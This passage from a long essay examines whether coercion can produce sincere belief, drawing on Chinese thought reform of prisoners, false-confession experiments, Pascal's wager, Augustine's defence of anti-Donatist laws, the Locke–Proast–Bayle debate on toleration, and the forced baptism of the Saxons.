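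These camps were a poor test of whether small concessions lead to belief. More than 40 percent of the prisoners had died in the first six months of captivity, so a man who signed a petition a year later knew that refusing might endanger his life. The daily lectures were also clumsy, and one lecturer told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. By mid-1951 the Chinese army had largely given up on converting the Americans and was focused on controlling them, so the low number of converts partly reflects a lack of effort.

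Twenty-one Americans and one Briton did refuse to go home, according to *On ‘modified human agents’*, an article about the neuroscientist John Lilly. The Americans were about half a percent of those who survived. Some of the 22 may have been sincere Communists, but anyone who had broadcast for the enemy also had reason to fear a court martial. Small concessions can trap a person without changing his mind, because each one makes it more dangerous to go back.

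### Confession in Chinese prisons

Communist officials in China put much more effort into reforming the foreign civilians they had arrested as spies. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961) describes interviewing 25 of these civilians, mostly missionaries, and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had been through a related programme. He met the foreigners in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, often within days of their release.

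A French doctor whom Lifton calls Charles Vincent had practised in China for twenty years. His interrogators told him he wasn't really a doctor and that medicine was a cover for spying. They kept him in chains, and his Chinese cellmates shouted at him to confess. He didn't know what to confess to, so he invented crimes. After two months the officials took off the chains, treated him kindly and showed him what they wanted. Lifton thinks this sudden leniency was crucial because it came when prisoners were close to breaking down and gave them a way out.

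Concessions also grew step by step. One priest at first refused to inform on others. A Chinese priest in his cell advised him to tell the Communists only what they already knew. Much later, the officials moved him in with a French priest who had held out in solitary confinement for months. He washed the French priest's clothes, helped him to rest, and advised him to confess whatever the Communists might already know. According to Lifton, each betrayal of this kind tied a prisoner more closely to his captors and made it harder to turn back.

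Schein explains that the officials ultimately wanted the prisoner to see things he had really done as crimes, not to make up a confession. A letter home about a trip through farmland could have given the Americans economic intelligence, so by the Communist definition it was espionage, whatever the writer had intended. A prisoner could accept this without believing anything false about his own actions. Schein thinks the cellmates were the main reason prisoners came to accept it. The cellmates were trying to reform themselves too, and once a prisoner began to see them as people and identify with one of them, he could understand how he looked guilty to them.

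Some prisoners seemed entirely convinced when they were released. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) quotes one who said in Hong Kong that an innocent person could never be arrested in China, and another who was grateful for such a light sentence.

These convictions mostly faded. Lifton visited many of his subjects in Europe and America three or four years later. He counted only one lasting convert among the 25, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon. He had heard of one or two more among scores of other former prisoners. Most of the 25 were harsher about Communism than they had been before their arrest. Schein and colleagues interviewed 15 former prisoners, some of them three to five years after release. They deliberately looked for people who had either been influenced or resisted successfully, so their results can't be used to estimate how common conversion was. In his 1960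 paper, Schein says that several American prisoners later wondered how they could ever have believed what they had said, several were still wavering, and several still thought they had been guilty and the Chinese had treated them leniently. He estimates that no more than about fifty Westerners received the full treatment.

A German merchant whom Lifton calls Kallmann had rejected Communism but kept his captors' practice of criticism and self-criticism, roughly the reverse of what they intended. He held sessions at home under the slogan "The Democratic Family." One of his children confessed to staying on the toilet to avoid drying the dishes. Soon the children all had too much homework to attend.

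Neither study shows what would have happened if the prisoners had stayed in China. The authorities expelled them to places where nearly everyone thought their confessions were absurd. Schein says that a change of attitude lasted only if it fitted a person's other values and found support at home. This matches Kelman's idea of identification, in which a view depends on a relationship and weakens when the relationship ends. Converts who stay under the same ruler, among other converts, don't lose that relationship or support. But if the later testimony of the Japanese prisoners at Fushun is sincere, leaving doesn't always undo the change.

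### Does "brainwashing" explain anything?

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" in the early 1950s, translating a Chinese expression that means "wash brain." The word soon suggested a secret technique based on Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. Schein found nothing "diabolical, new, or irresistible" in what the Chinese did. The CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein*, which also covers Lifton's book, agrees that there is no evidence that scientists played a significant part in designing the methods. The Communist parties developed them through trial and error as they tried to win wars and control people. The reviewer adds that the Russians and Chinese didn't understand how the methods worked any better than the Americans did, and advises readers to distrust anyone with a simple explanation.

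"Brainwashed" means that someone's mind was changed by force, but it doesn't explain what caused the change. To call Father Simon brainwashed is only to say that he went into prison an opponent of Communism and came out a supporter. The prisons combined hunger, lack of sleep, isolation, guilt, a unanimous group and the hope of release. Any of these could have mattered more for one prisoner than for another, and nobody varied them separately.

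### Confessing to something you didn't do

False confessions are the clearest evidence that people can come to believe a statement they were pressed to make. Psychologists who study them have borrowed Kelman's terms. In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows he is innocent but confesses to end the interrogation. In an internalized one, he comes to believe he did it.

Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel produced both in the laboratory in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996). Students typed letters read aloud, either slowly or quickly, by another student who was working for the experimenters. The experimenter had warned the typists not to touch the ALT key, next to the space bar, because it would crash the computer. After a minute the experimenters made the computer crash, and the experimenter accused the typist of hitting the key. None of the typists had hit it, and all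 of them denied it at first. The reader then said either that she had seen the typist hit the key or that she hadn't.

The experimenter handwrote a confession and asked each student to sign it. Signing would supposedly lead to a phone call from the professor. Outside, someone posing as the next participant asked what had happened. Kassin and Kiechel counted students as believing the accusation if they told this person without hedging that they had hit the key. Finally, the experimenter asked the students to reconstruct how it happened and noted whether they made up details.

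| Typing speed and witness | Signed | Believed it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow, false witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast, false witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |

In the slow group without a witness, about a third of the students signed, and none believed what they had signed. Belief became common only when a witness claimed to have seen the student do what the statement described. Signing alone therefore seems to have had little effect on belief, while the false evidence had a large one. Signing might still have strengthened a belief that the witness had started. To find out, the experimenters would have needed a group that heard the witness but was never asked to sign.

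Each group had fewer than 20 students, and the offence was hitting a key by accident, which anyone might do without noticing. A student couldn't be certain she hadn't hit it, and she had little reason to think the other student was lying. She may also have told the stranger outside a simple story to avoid a long explanation.

The same thing can happen when much more is at stake, as it did in a Connecticut murder case. In September 1973 Peter Reilly, who was 18, came home and found his mother dying of terrible injuries. State police questioned him for hours and taped much of it. They gave him a lie-detector test, told him he had failed, and suggested that he had killed her and blocked out the memory. Reilly at first denied it, then began to doubt himself, then said it really looked as though he had done it, and signed a confession. He took it back soon afterwards, but a jury convicted him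 of manslaughter. The state eventually dropped the case after evidence emerged from the prosecutor's files that he had been elsewhere at about the time of the attack.

Reilly's belief collapsed once he was away from the interrogators, but other people's beliefs have lasted much longer. Years after DNA testing had cleared her, Ada JoAnn Taylor, one of six people wrongly convicted of a 1985 murder in Beatrice, Nebraska, still described memories of taking part in the killing.

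Cases like these are hard to count. Kassin's (2025) review of police-induced false confessions cites databases of wrongful convictions as evidence that innocent people confess. But those databases include only people whose innocence has come to light, and a signed confession looks much the same whether or not the suspect believed it. Suspects who later withdraw a confession also have good reason to say they never believed it.

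A false confession also concerns a single event, and the suspect's memory of it may be weak enough for the police to fill in. A creed is harder to instil this way. Baruch could go back to his books and check what the bishop had told him about the Trinity, and when he did, he began to doubt. The prisoners in China were closer to Reilly's position. They remembered what they had done, but their accusers decided what counted as spying, so they had nothing to check the charge against.

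### From the small act to the belief

Experiments support the idea that a small concession makes a larger one more likely, though the average effect is modest and the experiments involve polite requests for good causes. Coerced people often make larger and larger concessions, as the priest in the Chinese prison did, but threats alone could explain that.

The next step, that acting changes how people see themselves, is largely an assumption. Freedman and Fraser proposed it to explain their results but didn't test it. Lifton's prisoners did become unsure who they were, but they were locked up for one to five years among people who insisted they were criminals, so we can't attribute the change to the statements they signed.

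There is even less evidence that a new self-image then produces belief in a creed. In the false confessions, coerced people do become sincere, but they seem to believe before they sign. The police first persuaded Reilly that he was probably a killer, using a test result he trusted, and then he signed a confession. If forced converts change in the same way, a ruler gains more from controlling what they hear and whom they trust than from collecting their signatures.

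## Can religious practice produce faith?

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal, in *Selections from Pascal’s Pensées*, had advice for people who want to believe in God but can't, which was to start behaving as though they did. It comes at the end of an argument that philosophers call the wager. Reason can't settle whether God exists, Pascal says, but everyone has to live one way or the other, so it makes sense to compare the stakes. If p is the chance that God exists, and believers then gain an infinite reward, betting on God is worth

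p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (some finite amount)

This is infinite however small p is, as long as it isn't zero, while betting against God is worth only something finite.

The unbeliever in Pascal's dialogue accepts the argument but says he is so made that he cannot believe. Pascal replies that more proofs won't help, because his passions are holding him back. He advises him to copy people who were once in the same position and began by taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal tells him, "Even this will naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness." When the unbeliever says that this is what he is afraid of, Pascal asks what he has to lose.

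### The machine and the gift

Pascal thought the advice would work because people are "as much automatic as intellectual." Proofs convince the mind, but nobody can keep them in view all day. Habit trains the automatic part of us, which he calls the automaton or the machine, and it can produce firm belief without proof. No one has proved that there will be a tomorrow, for example, yet people believe few things more firmly. Pascal says habit makes many people Christians, just as it makes others Turks, heathens or soldiers. He concludes that a person needs to see the reasons for a belief only once, but has to keep training the machine so that it doesn't incline toward the opposite belief.

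The phrase "deaden your acuteness" translates *vous abêtira*, the French quoted in Yamajo's *Une problématique dans le fragment « Infini rien »*. The verb comes from *bête*, which means both "beast" and "stupid," and interpreters still argue about how literally to take it. According to Oliva's *Aposta e bestificação* (2025), the historian Étienne Gilson thought in 1932 that Pascal was telling people to imitate animals, which Pascal's circle regarded as machines. Others reply that bodies don't believe anything, so the habit must be at least partly mental. Oliva argues that kneeling and praying affect the imagination, where they weaken the passions rather than reason. In another note, which supports this reading, Pascal observes that a man who hears often enough that he is a fool will believe it, and that he can do the same to himself by repeating it. Read this way, the advice is less alarming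 than telling people to make themselves stupid, although the unbeliever in Pascal's dialogue is alarmed by it.

Pascal didn't think holy water could produce saving faith, which he believed God puts in the heart as a gift. He names reason, custom and inspiration as the sources of belief, and says that only people who have inspiration are true Christians. He considers it superstitious to rely on outward forms, but proud to refuse them. Robbins (2015), in *Pascal and the Therapy of Faith*, concludes that habit can remove obstacles to ordinary human belief but can't secure God's grace. Pascal belonged to the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement that believed God could withdraw grace at any moment. His convert therefore can't be sure whether a feeling of certainty comes from God or from his own imagination, much as Bishop Fournier couldn't be sure of Baruch.

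There may also be no moment when he converts. Yamajo points out that the practice looks the same before and after, and that Pascal says he knelt both before and after writing the argument.

### Becoming just and becoming a believer

Aristotle had made a similar claim about character in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. People become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones, as they become builders by building. He asked how someone who isn't yet just could do just acts, and replied that a beginner can do what a just person does without doing it in the same way. A beginner can pay a debt because someone told him to, just as a child can produce a grammatical sentence because a teacher dictated it. A just person knows what he is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a settled character. As a test of character, Aristotle suggested that someone who abstains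 from excess and enjoys abstaining is temperate, while someone who resents it is not.

A virtue consists largely of tendencies to act, feel and notice things in certain ways, so practising the acts builds the virtue itself. God's existence is not a fact about the believer, so ten years of attending mass doesn't affect it. In *Epistemic rationality and Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) contrasts belief in God with the belief that one won't die of heart disease. Someone who starts living healthily gains a good reason for the second belief because healthy living makes such a death less likely, whereas nothing anyone does can make God more likely to exist.

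Religious practice can more easily explain how someone becomes devout, patient or good at praying than how they come to think the creed is true. These traits overlap with belief, because on Alston's account belief is a bundle of tendencies, and repetition could train some of them. But a builder discovers his mistakes when the wall falls down, and if God does not exist, it is hard to say what would correct someone who has masses said.

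### Believing on purpose

Pascal's advice rests on an argument that we can set out in steps:

1. Nobody can come to believe something simply by deciding to.
2. People can decide to take up a practice and keep at it.
3. The practice changes their passions, what they pay attention to and whom they spend time with.
4. These changes can change what they believe.
5. So people can bring about a belief in themselves indirectly.

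In his essay *Deciding to Believe*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of the claim that we can't simply decide to believe something. He thought this inability follows from what belief is, whereas our inability to blush on command is just a fact about people. Someone who could acquire beliefs at will could acquire one whether or not it was true, and would know that they could. But to believe something is to take it to be true. They couldn't produce a state of mind without regard to the facts, remember doing so, and still treat it as their view of the facts.

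Jonathan Bennett replied to Williams in 1990 by imagining a people called the Credamites, who can produce beliefs at will but immediately forget that they have done it. They don't seem contradictory, so Williams may have shown only that we can't will a belief while remaining aware that we willed it. Pascal's method takes months or years, which leaves plenty of time to forget. Robbins thinks the convert has to forget having chosen the training, or else believe that God prompted the choice. A religion that teaches that God draws people to himself makes it fairly easy to believe that God prompted it.

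Williams also distrusted slow methods. He described a man whose son has apparently drowned and who wants to believe that the boy is alive. If the man really wants his son to be alive, a hypnotist who gave him the belief wouldn't be giving him what he wants. If he wants only the belief, he will have to keep avoiding evidence, and avoiding one thing will require him to avoid others. This is a strong objection to acquiring beliefs that everyday experience keeps contradicting, but a weaker one to acquiring belief in God, which everyday experience contradicts less directly.

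The philosopher Stephen Davis defends Pascal in *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief*. He accepts that nobody could sincerely believe, even for a million dollars, that a twenty-foot rhinoceros with pink polka dots is hiding in the college gymnasium. But he thinks people can bring themselves to believe a claim if reason can't settle it, they strongly want to believe it, they see that believing it is in their interest, and they act as if they believed it.

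Davis has less evidence than he needs. He mostly appeals to common sense, adding a footnote on cognitive dissonance that mentions people paid a dollar to argue for higher tuition fees. The experiment in 39 laboratories makes the footnote's support look weaker than it did when he wrote. He also describes a student, the son of a minister, who badly wanted to believe and, as far as Davis knew, never did. Wanting to believe was evidently not enough, but the student isn't a counterexample, because Davis doesn't report that he tried living as a believer.

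Joining a church also changes who a person spends time with, and Warman and Efird explain in *After Pascal's Wager* how this could affect belief without new evidence. They imagine Sally, an agnostic who joins a religious community. At first, being wrong about God would embarrass her and might distance her from her friends, so she demands strong evidence. Among her new friends, the same mistake would do her little harm, so she accepts weaker evidence. They compare this to two café customers who have the same information about the cookies, one of whom has a peanut allergy. Only the customer without the allergy is ready to believe the cookies are free of nuts.

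The comparison works only if Sally's evidence already slightly favours God's existence, as they assume in their example. If it is evenly balanced, lower standards give her no more reason to believe than to disbelieve. They also don't discuss a drawback. Once all her friends belong to the church, deciding that God doesn't exist could lose her those friends, so she might become much harder to convince by arguments against God. This seems realistic but doesn't reflect so well on her reasoning.

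William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, doubted that the advice would work on most people. In *The Will to Believe*, he argued that the wager can persuade only people who already see the religion as a live possibility. If a man announced that he was the Mahdi, the awaited redeemer in Islam, and promised his followers infinite happiness, the same reasoning would not persuade most of James's readers. Pascal's first editors seem to have recognized this limit too. Davis quotes their note that the chapter was for people suspended between faith and atheism.

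James also complained that a faith adopted after such a calculation would lack "the inner soul of faith's reality," and that God might enjoy refusing to reward it. Davis answers that Pascal was describing a first step, and that a selfish motive can grow into a better one. This is psychologically plausible, since children who take up the piano to please their parents sometimes end up loving it.

### Does the seeker deceive himself?

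The philosopher J. L. Mackie accepted that Pascal's method could work, and objected to it for that reason. Davis quotes him as calling it a way of playing tricks on oneself and suppressing one's critical faculties. Whether Mackie is right depends on how religious practice changes a person's beliefs.

Religious practice may remove an obstacle to seeing the evidence. A man who loves gambling has a motive not to look closely at a religion that forbids it. If he gives up gambling, he may consider the religion more fairly. To people who say they would give up pleasure if they had faith, Pascal replies that they would soon have faith if they gave up pleasure. This needn't involve self-deception, any more than sobering up before reading a contract does. But a fairer reading leads to faith only if the evidence favours the religion. The practice can also create a new bias, since someone who has given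 up his pleasures for ten years has a reason to hope it wasn't for nothing.

Practice may also supply new evidence. Pruss considers a dilemma that once impressed him. If an agnostic expects going to Mass to reveal evidence of God, then she already has evidence that such evidence exists, and should become more confident now that God exists. If she expects it to change her mind in some other way, she is planning to believe irrationally. He answers that going to Mass can improve her chance of becoming a believer even if she doesn't expect her confidence to rise on average.

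Suppose she thinks God is 50 percent likely to exist and would count as a believer only above 90 percent. Pruss suggests that if God exists, going to Mass might have a 20 percent chance of visibly transforming her life. Suppose also that if God doesn't exist, the chance is 1 percent.

| After a period of going to Mass | Chance of this happening | Her confidence that God exists |
|---|---|---|
| Her life is transformed | 10.5% | 95% |
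| Her life is not transformed | 89.5% | 45% |

Her confidence still averages 50 percent across the possible outcomes, so she isn't cheating, and she now has about a one in ten chance of becoming a believer. But she will probably end up slightly more sceptical than she began, whereas Pascal promised that the practice would naturally make her believe. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only 1 percent of churchgoers would be transformed in a world without God. If friendship and routine would transform 15 percent of them in such a world, a transformation should raise her confidence only to 57 percent. Pruss himself doubts that Pascal was thinking of evidence at all.

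Mackie's charge is strongest where practice bypasses evidence. Repetition makes a claim familiar, nobody nearby raises doubts, and the person stops examining it. Warman and Efird quote a related objection from the philosopher Daniel Garber, who says that someone who studies Talmud and keeps kosher will come to believe in Judaism, and someone who joins a coven will come to believe in witchcraft. If every routine produces belief in its own creed, then that belief is not evidence for or against the creed.

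Warman and Efird reply that many good beliefs depend on accidents. A person might know that the Secret Ballot Act passed in 1872 only because they happened to take a course on British history. But the course taught that date because it was correct, and a different course wouldn't have taught that the Act passed in 1923. Different religious routines do lead to conflicting answers, so the comparison doesn't help their reply much.

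Davis answers the charge of dishonesty differently. He thinks that because reason can't settle the question and everyone must live either with or without belief, a seeker is entitled to try for the belief that would benefit her. This may excuse the attempt, but it doesn't make the belief more likely to be true. He also dislikes recommending pretence, and says the seeker should tell anyone who asks that she doesn't believe yet and is trying to learn how.

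### What happens to people who practise

Surveys can't easily show whether practice produces belief, because believers are more likely to attend services. A few researchers have avoided this problem by using lotteries or random assignment.

Pakistan used a lottery to allocate places in a government scheme for the hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer surveyed more than 1,600 applicants from the 2006 lottery several months after the pilgrims came home. Winners were roughly a quarter more likely than unsuccessful applicants to pray regularly in a mosque. They also relied less on local customs such as amulets and were more accepting of women's education and of people from other sects and religions. The researchers think these changes came mostly from meeting Muslims from around the world, so the study supports Pascal's point about company better than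 his point about ritual. All the applicants were already Muslims who wanted to go.

Prayer can change what believers experience. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann and her colleagues randomly assigned more than a hundred Christians to different exercises for half an hour a day, six days a week, for four weeks. Some prayed by vividly imagining scenes from the Gospels, while others listened to lectures about the Gospels. Those who prayed reported sharper mental images and a stronger sense of God's presence. The results suggest that training the imagination helps produce such experiences, though a seeker might count them as evidence of God.

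Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan tested the effect of religious teaching on more than 6,000 very poor households in 320 Philippine communities. An evangelical charity ran classes for about four months and included lessons in Protestant values and theology in a random selection of communities. Six months after the classes ended, people who had received the religious lessons were more religious than those who had not. After thirty months that difference had disappeared, although people who had received the lessons were still more likely to call themselves Protestant. Because the lessons taught doctrine directly, the study doesn't isolate the effect of religious practice, but it suggests that people can keep a new religious label after their increased religiosity fades.

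A proper test of Pascal's promise would have committed unbelievers live as believers for years. None of these studies did that, and none forced people to take part.

Pascal's seeker wants the practice to work. He chooses to go to Mass, can admit his doubts to the priest, and welcomes any warmth he feels there as a sign of progress. A forced convert may kneel at the same Mass while silently taking back every word he says. To him the same warmth may feel like a betrayal of his parents, and he can't safely tell anyone that he doesn't believe yet. Acting as if one believed is the condition on Davis's list that a ruler can most easily impose.

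The incentives also differ. In the wager, the reward goes to people who really believe, because God can tell. A ruler usually can't, so people can satisfy him by professing the faith. Pascal wrote that force puts terror into people rather than religion. But after years of hiding, a convert may tire of living a double life, or want to share his children's faith, and begin to wish he believed. Pascal's advice would then apply to him, though he would already have been going to Mass all that time.

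## Can force bring about sincere belief?

Augustine, bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, recalls in *Letter 93* (408) that he once opposed using force against heretics because he expected it to fill the Church with people pretending to be Catholics. He had wanted to use only argument to win over the Donatists, a rival church that had broken away early in the fourth century after refusing to accept a new bishop of Carthage. But he came to support the emperors' laws fining and exiling Donatists because the laws seemed to work.

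His first example is his home town. It had once been entirely Donatist, but fear of the emperors' edicts had made it Catholic. He writes that its people now hated Donatism so much that nobody would believe they had ever belonged to it.

He also reports what converts told him. Some had long meant to join the Catholics but kept putting it off. Some had known that the Catholics were right but couldn't break with custom. Others had believed false rumours about what Catholics offered on the altar, or had thought that any church would do. Others had never cared to look into the matter until they stood to lose something. He says that all of them thanked God for the laws.

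Augustine thought that fear had to be combined with teaching to produce belief. He writes that fear alone would be a kind of tyranny, and that habit would make it hard for people to accept teaching without it. In his account, fear made people drop a prejudice or examine something they had ignored, and they then willingly held what they had once rejected.

Augustine's evidence that force produced sincere belief is weak. The converts were talking to a bishop while the laws were still in force, and a convert who admitted joining only to avoid a fine would have risked trouble. Augustine and his colleagues also chose which cases to report, and people who were hiding their Donatism wouldn't have told him. Even if everyone he quotes was sincere, some of them say they already agreed with the Catholics before the law affected them, so it changed only what they professed.

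Historians usually date the change of church in Augustine's home town to the late 340s, and he was born in 354. Most of the fervent Catholics he knew there had probably grown up Catholic, so the town is better evidence about the children of coerced people than about the coerced people themselves.

Augustine's change of mind carries some weight as evidence because he had predicted that coercion would produce hypocrisy. He didn't return to that prediction, and about nine years later, in *Letter 185* to the Roman officer Boniface, he was still defending the laws against the Donatists.

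### Penalties and the will

Other churchmen held to Augustine's earlier opinion, as Alcuin did when he protested over the forced baptism of the Saxons. The English philosopher John Locke gave it its best-known defence. He wrote in Latin in Holland in 1685, just after Louis XIV had withdrawn toleration from French Protestants, according to Mark Goldie's introduction to *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (2010). The argument that Locke, in *Letter Concerning Toleration*, published in 1689 can be set out like this:

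1. What rulers have that other people lack is outward force, such as prison, torture and the seizure of property.
2. Penalties work on the will, by giving people a reason to choose differently.
3. What a person believes doesn't depend on the will.
4. So penalties can't produce belief.
5. Worship without belief saves nobody, and adds hypocrisy to the worshipper's other sins.
6. So rulers can't save anyone's soul by punishing them.

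Locke allows that a ruler may argue with his subjects, as anyone else may. But he says that only "light and evidence" can change an opinion, and punishing people with a fine gives them no evidence about God.

Bernard Williams later defended something close to the third step. The problem is in the fourth. Nobody can fall asleep just by deciding to, but people can go to bed, and a parent can send a child there. Similarly, if a person can train himself to believe, as Pascal advised, a ruler might be able to force him to undergo that training.

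### Thorns and briars

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, found this gap within a year. In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), he agrees that force can't convince anyone. But he thinks it can make people consider arguments that would convince them but that they would otherwise ignore. In that way force may help "indirectly and at a distance."

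Proast gives a fairly modern account of why people need force to make them reconsider their religion. They take it up because of their upbringing, admiration for someone, or worldly advantage, then grow fond of it because it is theirs. When challenged, they study how their own side answers the other, which leaves them more confident and less willing to listen. A penalty makes them ask whether it is worth suffering for a creed that, for all they know, is false.

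He wants only moderate penalties. He says that burning people, maiming them, taking their estates or starving them in prison makes the victims loathe the religion responsible and makes spectators suspect that the victims are right. Psychologists would now call part of this reactance. He defines the right amount of force only as whatever is ordinarily enough to make a sensible person weigh the question. He also concedes that people who defy the lesser penalties must eventually face the sword, so the scheme is less moderate than it sounds.

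Locke replied the same year, in *A Second Letter concerning Toleration*, that the law Proast was defending would punish the wrong people. It would fall on everyone outside the Church of England, including those who had studied the question for years, and would spare every Anglican who had never thought about it. Locke compared this to punishing all stammerers to stop them swearing.

There would also be no point at which the punishment should stop, because a magistrate can see whether a dissenter comes to church but not whether he has considered the arguments. A dissenter who examines everything and remains unconvinced therefore continues to be punished, while one who conforms without examining anything is let off. Locke came back to this in *A third letter for toleration*, where he says that Proast's penalties require only outward conformity. Any such law rewards compliance, whatever its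 author intends, and any thinking it causes is a by-product.

Locke also doubts that forcing people to consider arguments would lead them to the truth. He says most people can't see through the arguments of trained clergy, and even scholars make mistakes. He tells of two learned brothers named Reynolds, one Protestant and one Catholic, who exchanged papers on their differences. Each converted the other, and neither could ever convert his brother back.

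Locke's broadest objection is that force would serve false religions as well as the true one. He guesses that not one ruler in ten holds the true religion, so forcing people to consider would do at least ten times as much harm as good. This calculation is hasty, because a convert to a false religion is a loss to the true one only if he held it before. Suppose there are ten countries with 1,000 dissenters each, only one country has the true religion, and penalties convert a fifth of all dissenters to their ruler's creed. The true religion gains 200 people in its own country. If one in ten dissenters in the other nine countries held the true religion, it loses 180 people there, for a net gain of 20, and the other 1,620 converts exchange one error for another. If a quarter held it, it loses 450, so force does more harm than good, as Locke says, but not ten times more.

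Proast replies that a dissenter in a country with a false religion might examine that religion, find it false, and end up surer of the truth after suffering some "tolerable inconveniences." But this assumes that honest examination reliably leads to the true religion, which the example of the Reynolds brothers makes hard to believe.

In these replies, Locke now mostly argues that force will change minds in the wrong direction, or that nobody has the right to use it. He rarely still argues that force can't change minds.

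### Books, schools and company

Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, asks whether Locke's argument would dissuade a persecutor today, and calls it "inadequate and unconvincing." Like Proast, he begins with the point that people may not be able to choose their beliefs, but they can choose much of what shapes those beliefs, including what they read, whom they listen to and what they pay attention to. Force can control all of that. A ruler can make people learn a catechism and burn the books that might lead them away from it.

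Burning books matters more than it may seem to, because it avoids Locke's best objections. Unlike Proast's magistrate, a censor doesn't have to work out who has thought hard enough, since a book that no longer exists can't mislead anybody. The same is true of a ruler who picks the schoolteachers or closes the old meeting houses. Many of the people affected may never notice the coercion, so they have less to resent. Waldron therefore thinks that persecution can be a rational way to spread a creed. He also complains that Locke tells persecutors they are wasting their effort but says little about what they do to their victims.

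This looks correct as a criticism of steps 3 and 4. Locke's defenders have mostly answered that he cared about a different argument.

*Locke and the politics and theology of toleration* suggests that readers have mistaken a supporting claim, that force cannot produce belief, for the center of Locke's theory. The 1689 letter gives this some support. Locke lists that claim as the second of three considerations. The first is that neither God nor the people ever gave rulers authority over souls. In the third, he supposes that penalties could change minds, but objects that princes disagree about religion, so most of their subjects would be led into error. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, goes further and calls Waldron "egregiously in error" for claiming that Locke sided with persecutors over their victims.

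Other defenders move the argument from belief to sincerity. In an article for Oxford University Press, the philosopher Nicholas Jolley describes Locke as replying to Proast that force can't produce *sincere* religious belief, which is the only kind that matters to God. Whether this works depends on what "sincere" means. If it means that people really hold the belief and don't worship out of fear, force can produce it, at least in a child who has read only the permitted books. If it means that people reached the belief by their own free judgment, force can't produce it, but only by definition. Locke would still need to explain why God should care so much about how people came to a belief, when nearly everyone, as Proast noticed, gets their religion from their upbringing.

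All sides also take for granted that religion is chiefly a matter of belief. *Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke's Arguments for Toleration* (2022) points out that Christian sects agree that salvation requires correct belief. A ruler whose religion required only correct conduct could enforce it without changing anyone's mind, and Locke's second consideration wouldn't apply to him.

### If it works, what is wrong with it?

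People in this debate tend to conflate three questions: whether force can cause belief, whether a belief caused that way is rational or really the person's own, and whether anyone may cause it. Augustine infers that the laws are just from the fact that they succeeded. Proast openly makes the same kind of inference, arguing that if force is useful and necessary for saving souls, somebody must have a right to use it, or God would have left mankind without the means. In step 6, Locke argues in the opposite direction, that nobody has a right to use force because it fails. His case for toleration therefore depends on a psychological claim that looks false.

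How rational a forced belief is depends a good deal on the method. If the law makes someone attend a sermon and he finds the argument good, his reason for believing is as good as if he had come by chance. His position is worse if agreeing would also end his fines, because he then has a motive to be convinced. It is worse still if the ruler has banned all replies to the sermon, because the listener may reason well but only from what someone else has chosen for him to hear. One test is whether he would keep the belief after learning how he came by it and hearing the other side. Many ordinary beliefs would also fail that test, so failing it doesn't show that a belief is insincere.

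Locke's 1690 argument about whether the magistrate may use force is better than his 1689 one. He argues that castration might, "indirectly and at a distance," help lustful men to be chaste and so to be saved, but Proast wouldn't let the magistrate castrate them. Showing that force is useful therefore isn't enough to show that it is lawful. This argument holds even if everything Waldron says about books and schools is true.

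Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant exile in Holland, had already made a case against coercion that would hold even if force could produce sincere belief. His *Philosophical Commentary* (1686) is about the words "compel them to come in," from a parable in Luke's Gospel, which Augustine had quoted to defend laws enforcing religious conformity. French churchmen had recently reprinted two of Augustine's letters to justify the treatment of Protestants, and Bayle later added a third part to answer the letters.

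Bayle argues that it is a sin to do what you believe God forbids, even if you are mistaken. He compares an honest heretic to a wife who takes an impostor for her husband. She does no wrong by treating him as her husband, but she would if she shut him out while still believing he was. On his view, a ruler who threatens people into joining a church they think is false makes them act against their consciences. Some may later come to believe, but the ruler has still made them sin, and many others will keep sinning each time they attend.

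Bayle saw an awkward consequence of his principle that people must follow even a mistaken conscience. A persecutor who sincerely thinks God wants him to persecute seems obliged to do it. Bayle can condemn what such a man does to others, but he has trouble explaining why the man should stop.

Bayle's other argument is that every sect can claim the same right to use force. He imagines the emperor of China asking some missionaries what they will do about subjects who refuse to listen. If they answered honestly that their religion orders them to use force once they can, the emperor would be right to expel them at once. Locke makes a similar point in the *Third Letter*, telling Proast that the king of Denmark is as much the judge of true religion in Copenhagen as the king of England is at home.

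Augustine tried to avoid this problem by telling his correspondent that what matters is whether people are forced into something good or bad. But the Donatists would have said that their own church was the good one. Augustine himself points out that they were the first to take the quarrel to an emperor, when they asked Constantine to act against the bishop of Carthage. He mentions this to show that they had no right to complain, but it supports Bayle's argument at least as well.

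## How did the Saxons and Scandinavians become sincere Christians?

Augustine's main example of successful coercion was a single town, but Charlemagne, king of the Franks, tried to coerce a whole people. The Saxons of what is now northern Germany were pagans without a king when he first attacked them in 772, and they fought him on and off until 804. By the 960s a Saxon emperor was founding bishoprics among his pagan neighbours. The Scandinavians also became Christian over a few generations, mostly between 950 and 1100, but no Christian power conquered them. Comparing the two peoples gives some idea of how much the conquest mattered.

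### Baptism as surrender

Charlemagne's army began by destroying the Irminsul, a tree or column that the Saxons believed held up the sky. Baptism then became one of the terms of peace. In 776 Charlemagne put down a revolt, and the defeated Saxons came to the river Lippe with their wives and children. According to De Re Militari's *The years 775 to 776 from the Annals*, a translation of the Frankish royal annals, they accepted baptism there and handed over as many hostages as the king wanted.

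Nobody could have taught such a crowd much. Sanmark (2004), in *Power and Conversion*, finds that converts in this period usually had only to recite a formula. In one formula from Saxony, they had to renounce the devil and the gods Tunaer, Woden and Saxnote.

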